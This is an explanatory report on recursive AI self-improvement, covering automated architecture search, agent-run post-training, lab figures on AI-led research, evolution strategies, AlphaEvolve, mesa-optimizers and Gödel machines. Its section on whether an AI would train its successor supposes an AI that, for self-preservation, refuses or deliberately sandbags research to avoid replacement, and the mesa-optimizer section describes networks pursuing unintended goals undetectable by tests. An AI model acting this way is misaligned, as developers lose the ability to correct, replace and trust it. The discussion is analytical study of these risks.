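The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Exploration took about half of that, or less than six GPU-hours per design. In the final test, the best design averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. Xu and colleagues correctly describe the design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are under one percentage point (0.97 and 0.34).

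The paper's results don't justify the comparison in its earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which refers to the program that beat the world's best Go players. DeltaNet was a weak baseline at that size, since three quarters of the first designs beat it. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed the gap.

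Xu and colleagues also report that the number of record-setting designs rose in a nearly straight line with the number of experiments. They take this as a sign that more computing power reliably leads to more discoveries. It does, in the sense that more attempts produce more successes. But a constant chance of success per attempt would also produce a straight line, so this trend isn't evidence that the system got better at searching.

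A language model traced the origin of each design component and attributed 51.7% of them to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of components were attributed to original thought.

Still, the work has held up in some respects. Design rules drawn from the winning designs also improved three other families of network, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. Two shorter reruns with a different language model ended with similar scores. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) has since applied this kind of loop to training data and training algorithms as well. The field may advance through small gains anyway. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's progress in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

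ASI-Arch did not improve itself, however. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did the research, and neither model uses any of the 105 designs. To make the process recursive, a developer would have to build a model capable of doing the research on one of these designs, then use that model in the next search.

### Why small results may not carry over to large models

A full training run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models and hope that the ranking holds. There is a mathematical reason why it may not. A network's error usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and two designs can have curves of different steepness. Suppose that design A's error is 4.0 × C^(−0.05) and design B's is 4.2 × C^(−0.06), where C is the compute as a multiple of the small experiment:

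| Compute (C) | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.42 |

A does better in the small experiment, but B overtakes it at about 130 times the compute. A careful researcher would measure both designs at the first two sizes and fit curves to predict where they cross, but extrapolating magnifies measurement errors. If the second measurement is off by 1%, the prediction for 10,000 is off by about 4%, roughly the difference between the two designs at that point.

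Liu and colleagues saw a reversal like this in practice. They searched with models of 150 million weights, then trained the winner and three human designs at 1.3 billion, using roughly 60 times the compute. On common-sense reasoning, the order changed:

| Design | Accuracy at 150 million weights | Accuracy at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GDN | 42.88% | 53.73% |
| KDA | 41.94% | 53.90% |
| GDN2 (the starting design) | 43.60% | 52.65% |
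| The agents' design | 43.29% | 54.53% |

GDN2 ranked first of the four in the small test but last at the larger size, so a laboratory that chose by the small test would have picked the worst one. The differences are all under two points, so chance may account for some of the change in ranking. The agents' design led in every category at the larger size, but its advantage over GDN2 in retrieving facts from a text shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4.

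That advantage had looked far bigger during the search. On the quick retrieval test that guided the agents, the new design scored 50.0% against 28.9% for GDN2. On the full test at the same model size, the scores were 29.8% and 25.8%. The quick test used fewer examples and an easier form of question. Choosing the top scorer also tends to inflate its score, and the inflation grows with the number of candidates. If all 1,773 of ASI-Arch's designs had the same true quality, luck alone would put the top score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average.

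Small tests can miss other problems. A step size that suits a small network may make training unstable in a large one. Some skills are so weak in small models that every design scores close to guessing, so the test can't show which design is better. And a design that runs well on one chip may waste time when thousands of chips have to exchange results. Engineers can find such problems only by running larger, more expensive tests, which is why extrapolation is slow and why people still make the final judgment.

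### Training a 30-billion-weight model without people

Training starts with pretraining, which builds a network from random weights and a vast amount of text, and takes most of the time and money. Post-training then adjusts the network, for example to make it reason better or follow instructions. Agents have made public progress on post-training.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that post-trained a 30-billion-weight Nvidia model to do well in a public contest on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from copies of the same model and code. One ran the standard recipe to measure chance variation, and the other seven tried changes to, for example, the data mix or the training schedule. A separate agent collected the results, and another rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next eight agents should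 try and avoid.

| Round | Internal test score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of roughly 4,000. In the third round, agents found that they could raise the internal score by training hard on equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, but the contest score barely changed. Under the fourth round's policy, agents were to distrust the internal score and look for changes that might lower it while improving the contest score. The internal score then fell and the contest score rose.

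Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That overstates it a little, since the policy-writing agent's fixed instructions already required it to trust the contest score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them. The agents did find the cause of the gap themselves. The contest score also guided the search from round to round, so 0.86 isn't a fully independent measure, and the result comes from one campaign on one kind of puzzle.

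An earlier version, modelled on a human team, had specialised agents for data, training and evaluation. It failed because each agent built on the others' half-finished work, and nobody could tell which change had caused which effect. In the successful version, every round starts again from the original model, and only the search policy carries over. This is recursive in a narrow sense, since the policy shapes the search for further improvements. But the trained model plays no part in the research, so a better model doesn't improve the next round.

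The research loop gets harder to run as models get larger. Some loops that use small models limit each experiment to five minutes, so an agent that gets a strange result can repeat the experiment. With a model of 30 billion weights, a trial takes hours or days and occupies several of Nvidia's large processors. Shi and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a trial costs a thousand times as much as one with a model the size of GPT-2. They have also run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

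A broader test suggests where agents do well. PostTrainBench gives an agent a model fresh from pretraining and scores the result on seven benchmarks. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for a model with 4 billion weights:

| Who did the post-training | Average | Calling software tools | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
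| The model's developer | 44.8 | 84.0 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the raw model and the developer's official version. Its version was better than the official one at calling software tools, where a program can check the answer, but far worse at open-ended requests, whose quality is a matter of judgement.

### Evaluation, release and the five levels

Developers who automate evaluation need to know that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 studies of systems described as recursive self-improvement. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and checked the results. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four gave the old and new improvers the same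 starting point and budget. The other 22 may be right, but a better starting system could explain their gains equally well.

Release remains a human decision, and the reasons are as much about responsibility as ability. Even the most ambitious plan for automating the loop keeps it that way. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap that Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, ranks systems by how much of their own improvement they control. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels:

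1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It diagnoses its weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt after deployment.
5. It redesigns the improvement process itself.

Even at the fifth level, people can set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, limit the computing power and block a release. Duan and colleagues placed 75.4% of 491 existing papers in the first two levels and 5.9%, about 29 papers, in the fifth. A-Evolve-Training looks like a second-level system because, although it rewrites its own search policy as a fifth-level system might, it does so under rules it can't change.

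The levels measure control, not speed or skill. A first-level laboratory with excellent engineers could improve its models faster than a fifth-level program that makes small changes to a toy system. Reaching the fifth level also doesn't mean that the redesigned process works better.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He said that programs that refine themselves through feedback have existed for decades, and that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results thoroughly in the real world. The hardware condition seems too strict, because better software on the same chips is still an improvement, though slow chip-making would eventually limit further gains. His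 point about testing is harder to answer. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the same outlet that the handover would be gradual, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built.

### What the laboratories say about their own research

Researchers outside the AI companies experiment on small models because they can't afford large ones. The public depends on what the companies choose to report about the full loop, in which neural networks design and train their successors.

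In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked with full autonomy.

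Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. A model may misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person did the thinking before writing anything down. The company says other developers could produce the same index from their own records and have a third party check it, which would help.

The index also doesn't measure acceleration. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Faster work on the tasks it shares with people would add to that. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's estimate for Anthropic is of how fast benchmark scores rise, not how fast research goes.

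People can't watch all this work directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

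In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

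An independent test from July 2026 went less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further attempt at one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. The test covered only two papers, the judges had their own work to compare with, and GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken both models.

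The companies' figures can be accurate even though the papers were rejected, because the companies mostly count tasks, and a research project is a long chain of them. If a project requires ten sound decisions in a row and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the project succeeds only about 35% of the time. The same agent is very useful with a supervisor who catches its mistakes, so it could lead a quarter of a company's tasks and still be unable to produce a good paper alone.

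### Would an AI want to train its successor?

The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI able to build a better successor might choose not to, although the discussion so far has assumed that it would. If the AI has aims of its own, a more capable successor with different aims could stop it from achieving them. Nobody can reliably check a trained network's aims, and the AI would face the same opaque list of weights that people do. It would have the same reason to fear its successor as people have to fear AI. The argument is awkward for anyone who expects a rapid and dangerous intelligence explosion, because it starts from their own premise that aims are hard to instil and verify.

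Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it doesn't train a successor. A successor would achieve all of it if it shared the AI's aims, and none otherwise. Training the successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of shared aims exceeds 60%.

Fear of a successor restrains an AI much less when it has competitors. If another system or company is about to build a more powerful AI anyway, an AI that builds no successor might achieve only 10% of what it wants, so a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its aims becomes a good bet. Human laboratories are in a similar position. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses how to choose whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

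The strength of the argument also depends on which part of the system changes. An AI that rewrites its scaffold keeps its weights and probably most of its aims. A new architecture needs new weights, so an AI would have the most reason to hesitate before changing its architecture. It could try to make the change through many small steps that seem safe, but its aims might drift a little with each one.

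A capable AI might also be better than people at checking a successor. It could run thousands of tests, record all the activity inside the successor's network and compare the successor's responses with its own. But a successor capable enough to be worth building might be able to behave well only during the tests. Current models can repair some faults in a network's weights, but that falls far short of determining the network's goals.

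The AI may also have no aims that give it a reason to avoid being replaced. A model that simply does what its developer asks would train a successor when asked. One that cares only about the developer's goals would need to know whether the successor serves those goals, but would lose nothing by being replaced.

Finally, a reluctant AI may not be able to prevent its replacement, since people could train the successor themselves or use a different model. The reluctant AI could refuse openly or do the research badly on purpose. Deliberately poor work would be hard to tell from ordinary failure, since most ideas in AI research don't work. The experiments with ASI-Arch, A-Evolve-Training and PostTrainBench can't show whether any model would behave this way, because none of the agents was training a network that would replace it.

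## Self-improvement by evolutionary search

ASI-Arch picked network designs by trial and selection, but it trained every one of them by gradient descent. Evolutionary search can also set a network's weights directly, or come up with a new way of training. Writers use the word "evolved" for three quite different things:

| What evolves | When the search runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A network's weights | During training | A language model trained with evolution strategies |
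| A learning rule or training program | Before training | AutoML-Zero |
| Answers to a problem | While the system is at work | AlphaEvolve |

A network with evolved weights may do no searching after training ends. AlphaEvolve searches constantly, but it uses language models that Google trained by gradient descent.

### Training with scores instead of slopes

Evolution strategies, the main method for evolving the weights of large networks, date from the 1960s. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought them to deep networks. A program makes n copies of a network with weights θ and adds random noise to each. Copy i receives σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy attempts the task and gets a score, F. The program then estimates how the score changes with each weight:

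estimated slope = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i

It multiplies each copy's noise by that copy's score, averages the results, and moves θ a small step in the direction of that average. It then discards the copies and starts again.

Suppose a network has two weights. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to the score, and changing the second has no effect. A copy with noise (1, −1), scaled by σ, scores 2σ above the original. Dividing that gain by σ and multiplying by the noise gives a gradient estimate of (2, −2). A copy with noise (1, 1) gives (2, 2). The average of the two estimates is (2, 0), which is correct. Each copy alone gives a wrong value for the second weight because a single score combines the effects of both weights.

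More weights mean more of these errors to average away. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that for d weights and n copies, the squared error is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the true slope, as long as the score changes linearly over small distances. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, describe the error in a single step, which moves √((d − 1)/n) units in random directions for every unit it moves along the true slope. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 units. Making the two distances equal would take about 7 billion copies, whereas gradient descent gets every slope from one backward sweep.

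Larger networks therefore take a lot of computation to train this way. A network ten times as large needs ten times as many copies for the same accuracy, and each copy takes ten times as much computation to run. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) conclude in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights.

### How thirty copies can be enough

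Evolution strategies have improved large language models, although this calculation implies they should be useless for them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to adjust every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies per step. The paper compared them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and uses gradients to make those answers more likely. Both methods were tested on Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method raised it to 55.1%.

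Dailey and colleagues, some of whom worked on that experiment, later found that for most of a training run, all 30 copies did worse than the network they came from, yet the network kept improving.

The explanation is partly geometric. Random changes to billions of weights average out, so every copy ends up almost exactly the same distance from the original and loses about the same amount by moving away. The differences between their scores therefore still show which directions are better. The combined step is also much shorter than the noise, about one eleventh as long with the experiment's settings. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, the step does about 120 times less harm than the noise did, and the small gain along the true slope can outweigh that harm.

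Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only in the direction of the best copy, but this worked less well than combining all 30. The method is therefore closer to gradient descent with a very noisy gradient than to survival of the fittest, since none of the copies is fitter than its parent and none survives.

Qiu and colleagues suggested one possible reason why the 15,000 units of random movement do so little damage, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) repeats it. A trained language model may have relatively few directions that matter for a new task, so movement in the other directions would hardly affect the score.

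### Forgetting, and a disputed comparison

Training with evolution strategies might affect a model's other abilities, though. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used them to train a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, an older test of everyday reasoning. Its Countdown score stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best. With GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the HellaSwag score stayed level. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of them practically unchanged.

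The evidence on forgetting covers only one model and one older skill. Qiu and colleagues also found the reverse when they trained a model to give shorter answers. For similar rewards, evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did. But if the forgetting is general, evolution strategies have the same weakness as SEAL.

Abdi and colleagues also dispute the claim that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. Both groups tested the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown. Qiu's group got 37.3% with evolution strategies and 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi's group got 53.0% and 56.4%. The GRPO score was more than 40 points higher in Abdi's test, so the original advantage may have come largely from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation,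 settings or scoring could explain the discrepancy.

### Millions of copies and new architectures

Training a model from random weights is much harder than adjusting a trained one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that made this practical at a small scale. Ordinary noise for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 17 million random numbers for each copy of the model. EGGROLL draws one list of 4,096 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, and multiplies them to fill the matrix. The copies can then share most of their arithmetic, which makes training about a hundred times as fast for large models with many copies. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance for a matrix of this size.

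Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with 1,048,576 copies per step. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by a basic form of gradient descent, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The experiment does show that evolution can train a network that ordinary gradient descent can't handle directly. All the evolved model's weights were whole numbers, and its only nonlinear step was cutting off values that grew too large.

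Architecture can also reduce the noise. Chaubard and colleagues split a language model into separate experts, trained each on its own kind of text, and scored each separately so that noise in one expert no longer obscured the score of another. With two experts and about 150 GPU-hours, test error fell to 1.76 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 2.00 or more for undivided models trained with similar methods. However, the experts can't learn from one another, and the models had only 8.44 million weights.

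Evolution strategies let many computers train a model together while exchanging only scores, because each machine can regenerate the others' noise from shared random seeds. Pooling gradients for a terabyte-sized model can mean sending a terabyte at every step, whereas 30 scores fit in a text message. A developer could therefore, in principle, train a model across machines with slow connections, though each machine would still need room for the model.

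None of this is recursive yet. The network being trained has no part in the search, and a better network doesn't improve the formula.

### Learning rules that machines discovered

Evolutionary search can become recursive when it modifies the learning rule. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve learning procedures along with the solutions they produce.

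In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tested how far evolution could get without human designs. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The programs started empty. Evolution added, removed or altered basic mathematical operations, tested the results on small image-sorting tasks and copied the better programs. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. The best program told two types of image apart with about 84% accuracy, compared with about 82% for a simple hand-designed network. The search was very wasteful, because working programs are extremely rare among random ones, and the result performed well below the image networks of its day.

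Luke Metz and colleagues, also at Google, came closer to recursion in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021). A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating weights, using the slopes to compute how far to move each weight. Normally a hand-written rule trains the learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues instead started with a group of randomly initialized optimizers and had them train one another. They used evolution strategies to estimate the slopes and selection to keep the better optimizers. Progress was slow at first but sped up as the optimizers got better at training one another.

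This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, since each gain helps produce the next, but it is confined to one narrow skill. A better optimizer can get more out of each training step, but it can't supply missing data or choose a better goal. The method was also hard to scale up. For *VeLO* (2022), many of the same researchers used about 4,000 chip-months to train a general-purpose optimizer. It needed no tuning on many tasks, but did poorly on networks much larger than those it was trained on.

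The strongest result so far is a reinforcement-learning rule described in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025). Many agents played Atari games while a second network, the rule, used their actions, predictions and rewards to determine how each agent should change. Some of the predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the rule could shape what the agents learned to predict. The researchers then adjusted the rule so that agents trained with it earned more reward. It beat the hand-designed rules on Atari and also did well on games that weren't used to discover it.

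Gradient descent found the rule, although it is often mentioned alongside evolved algorithms. The method calculated how changes to the rule would affect the agents' later rewards. This took about 600 million game steps for each of the 57 games, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments. So a machine can, without using evolution, find a better learning rule than people have, and using gradients may take less computation where they exist. The rule didn't improve the procedure that discovered it.

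### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, wrote that most AI researchers are looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will later put them together. He argued that combining them could be extraordinarily difficult, because there may be hundreds of parts and they may interact in unexpected ways.

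Clune proposed building an algorithm that generates the whole system. It would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and create the environments in which its agents learn. He gave two reasons to expect this to work. First, biological evolution has already produced general intelligence without a designer. Second, learned parts of machine learning systems have repeatedly outperformed hand-designed ones once there was enough computing power, as happened with the features used to recognise images.

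The proposal to generate environments is the least familiar of the three. In the POET experiment, Clune and colleagues evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that crossed them. Some walkers mastered courses on which direct training had failed, because they had first learned something useful on a different course. A fixed list of tests includes such preparatory courses only if its author happens to think of them.

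The main objection is the amount of computation the search might need. Evolution ran across a whole planet for billions of years, and nobody knows how much of that computation was necessary. Clune expected shortcuts to save a great deal of it, but couldn't say how much. Progress since 2019 supports him only in part. Language models learn nearly everything from data, as he would predict, but people designed their architecture and training algorithm. He also acknowledged that the approach could produce powerful AI that nobody understands, which makes it riskier than building a system from known parts.

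### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids some of the waste by having language models write the mutations. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
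2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the parent. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, starting with cheap tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The new version enters the database with its score.

The database keeps good programs of different kinds and lets several groups develop separately, which stops one early success from taking over. When the researchers removed either the evolutionary loop or the background information in the prompt, results got worse.

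Novikov and colleagues report several uses of AlphaEvolve inside Google. In one, it wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, where a machine can have idle processors but no free memory. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code for multiplying matrices by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a feedback loop, because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations. But the figures imply that this code accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. If every round of improvement saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at one round every three months. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate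 and say the feedback takes months. Google reported the 23% and 1% figures, and outsiders can't check them. A faster training run also doesn't make the next Gemini better at writing mutations, unless Google spends the saved time on more training.

### How a searching system would improve itself

Evolutionary search can improve a network with opaque weights because it doesn't require a diagnosis of what is wrong, whereas a network that edits its own weights by measurement needs at least a rough one. It can also improve several connected parts at once. Sarkar and colleagues suggest training language models together with ordinary programs, such as calculators or memory stores, that gradients can't pass through. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives a smaller example. Its training score compares a model's answer with the model's separate statement about whether it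 knows the answer, a relationship that standard gradient-based training handles poorly.

Evolutionary search needs a large number of tests, so turnaround time matters more than for any other method. A thousand machines can run a million one-second tests in about 17 minutes, but nobody can afford a million full training runs. A searching system would therefore make most of its progress on scaffolds, small programs and small models. As with ASI-Arch, it would be uncertain whether small-scale results carry over to large models. Cheaper computing would help. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of a fixed AI workload could fall fourfold each year if current trends continue. At that rate, a search that costs a million dollars today would cost about a thousand in five years.

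Every candidate also needs a score. AlphaEvolve works for matrix multiplication because a computer can check each program's answer and time how long it runs. Nobody has a comparable test for good judgment or for choosing a worthwhile research question. A search that runs millions of tests also has many chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring program.

Evolutionary search may produce results that nobody designed or understands, though this depends on what evolves. An engineer can read AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula before using it. Evolved weights are as opaque as trained ones, and there is no design rationale behind them to record.

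### When training produces a searcher

A network can also learn to search without anyone programming it to. Gradient descent and evolution both select networks that score well. On a task with too many situations to memorise, such as finding the way through unfamiliar mazes, the best network may be one that considers possible routes and picks a good one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

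The concern was that a network could search for something that only coincided with the intended goal during training, because training evaluates only the network's behavior. For example, a network trained to solve mazes might look for green doors because every exit it has seen had one.

In 2019 this was mostly theory, but researchers have since found networks that look ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of a strong chess program, Leela Chess Zero, with its usual search program switched off. From activity inside the network, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with one clearly best line. When they interfered with the activity at the squares of future moves, the network chose its current move less well, which suggests that it uses the information. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes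 before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that led to another.

Other experiments suggest that networks can learn to learn. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. After training, the networks' internal calculations closely matched steps of gradient descent, even though their weights no longer changed. The networks had learned an optimisation method, but only for a very simple problem.

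Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) found separate evidence that agents can learn unintended goals. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had kept its skill but had learned the wrong goal. The experiment didn't show that the agent searched internally, and the chess and rhyming studies found no goal other than the one in training. Hubinger and colleagues warned about a network that combines the two by searching internally for ways to reach an unintended goal. Such a network would be hard to detect from scores alone, because it could do as well on every test as a network with the intended goal.

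## Provable self-modifiers, brain-like learners and emulated brains

A provable self-modifier is a program that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Its appeal is that a mathematical proof covers cases nobody has tested, so it could in principle rule out an unintended goal that tests miss. Brain-like learners, which work the way the brain does, and emulated brains, which are digital copies of individual people's brains, also differ sharply from today's networks. Nobody has yet built any of the three at a scale that would matter.

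### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out the best-known provable self-modifier in mathematical detail. The design starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements assumed to be true) about the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function. The utility function is the quantity the machine should maximise, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

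The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite the machine's code, and then tries to prove this inequality:

u(run the candidate now) > u(leave the code as it is)

Here u is the expected utility from the machine's current state onwards. If the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The candidate may also replace the utility function, but only if the replacement counts as an improvement under the old one.

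The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find later if it kept searching. Suppose the current code would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a candidate rewrite would earn 110. If another hour of searching would find a candidate that earns 125, leaving the code alone for now is worth about 125, so the inequality is false and the machine should wait. It follows that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for another, which is Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem.

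That guarantee is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. The machine may never find a rewrite, and the guarantee holds only relative to the axioms. If the axioms are consistent but wrong about the world, the machine could prove that a harmful change is a good one.

### Why proofs are costly and rare

Schmidhuber's initial search procedure tries short programs that write proofs. It runs in phases, each with twice as many steps as the last, and a program's share of the steps halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose the right program is 50 bits long and needs 1,000 steps. It first gets that many in phase 60, which can take about 10^18 steps, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. If the program were 70 bits long, it would first get enough steps in a phase about a million times as long.

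The procedure is still optimal in the sense that, as problems get harder, its running time grows no faster than that of the best proof-writing program. This definition ignores constant factors, and the difficulty here is the size of the constant factor. The machine may later speed up its search, but it has to find the first proof with the original, slow version.

Some changes should be easy to prove useful. One of Schmidhuber's examples is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is clearly worth the moment it takes. In another, a robot with an empty fridge can prove at 8 p.m. that it should leave for a shop that closes at 8.30, without planning the whole route. But most improvements that AI researchers make are hard to prove useful. For example, whether a new form of attention will help a language model depends on facts about text and training that nobody can derive from axioms.

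Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine only has to prove that a change helps on average, but someone must supply the starting probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these are arbitrary, so a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the problem by relying on test scores instead of proofs.

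### Löb's obstacle

Even with unlimited time to search for proofs, a system that acts only on proof has trouble establishing that its successors can be trusted. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses a simplified agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent takes a safe default action, such as doing nothing, unless it has a proof, in some formal system T, that another action is at least as good.

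Suppose this agent considers creating a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't check every future action of the successor in advance, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only on what it proves, and whatever it proves is true. To make the second half of that argument, T would have to prove the following for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any useful T. If T proves that line for some φ, then T also proves φ. The reasoning takes four steps.

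1. Construct a sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does so, and the two together give φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
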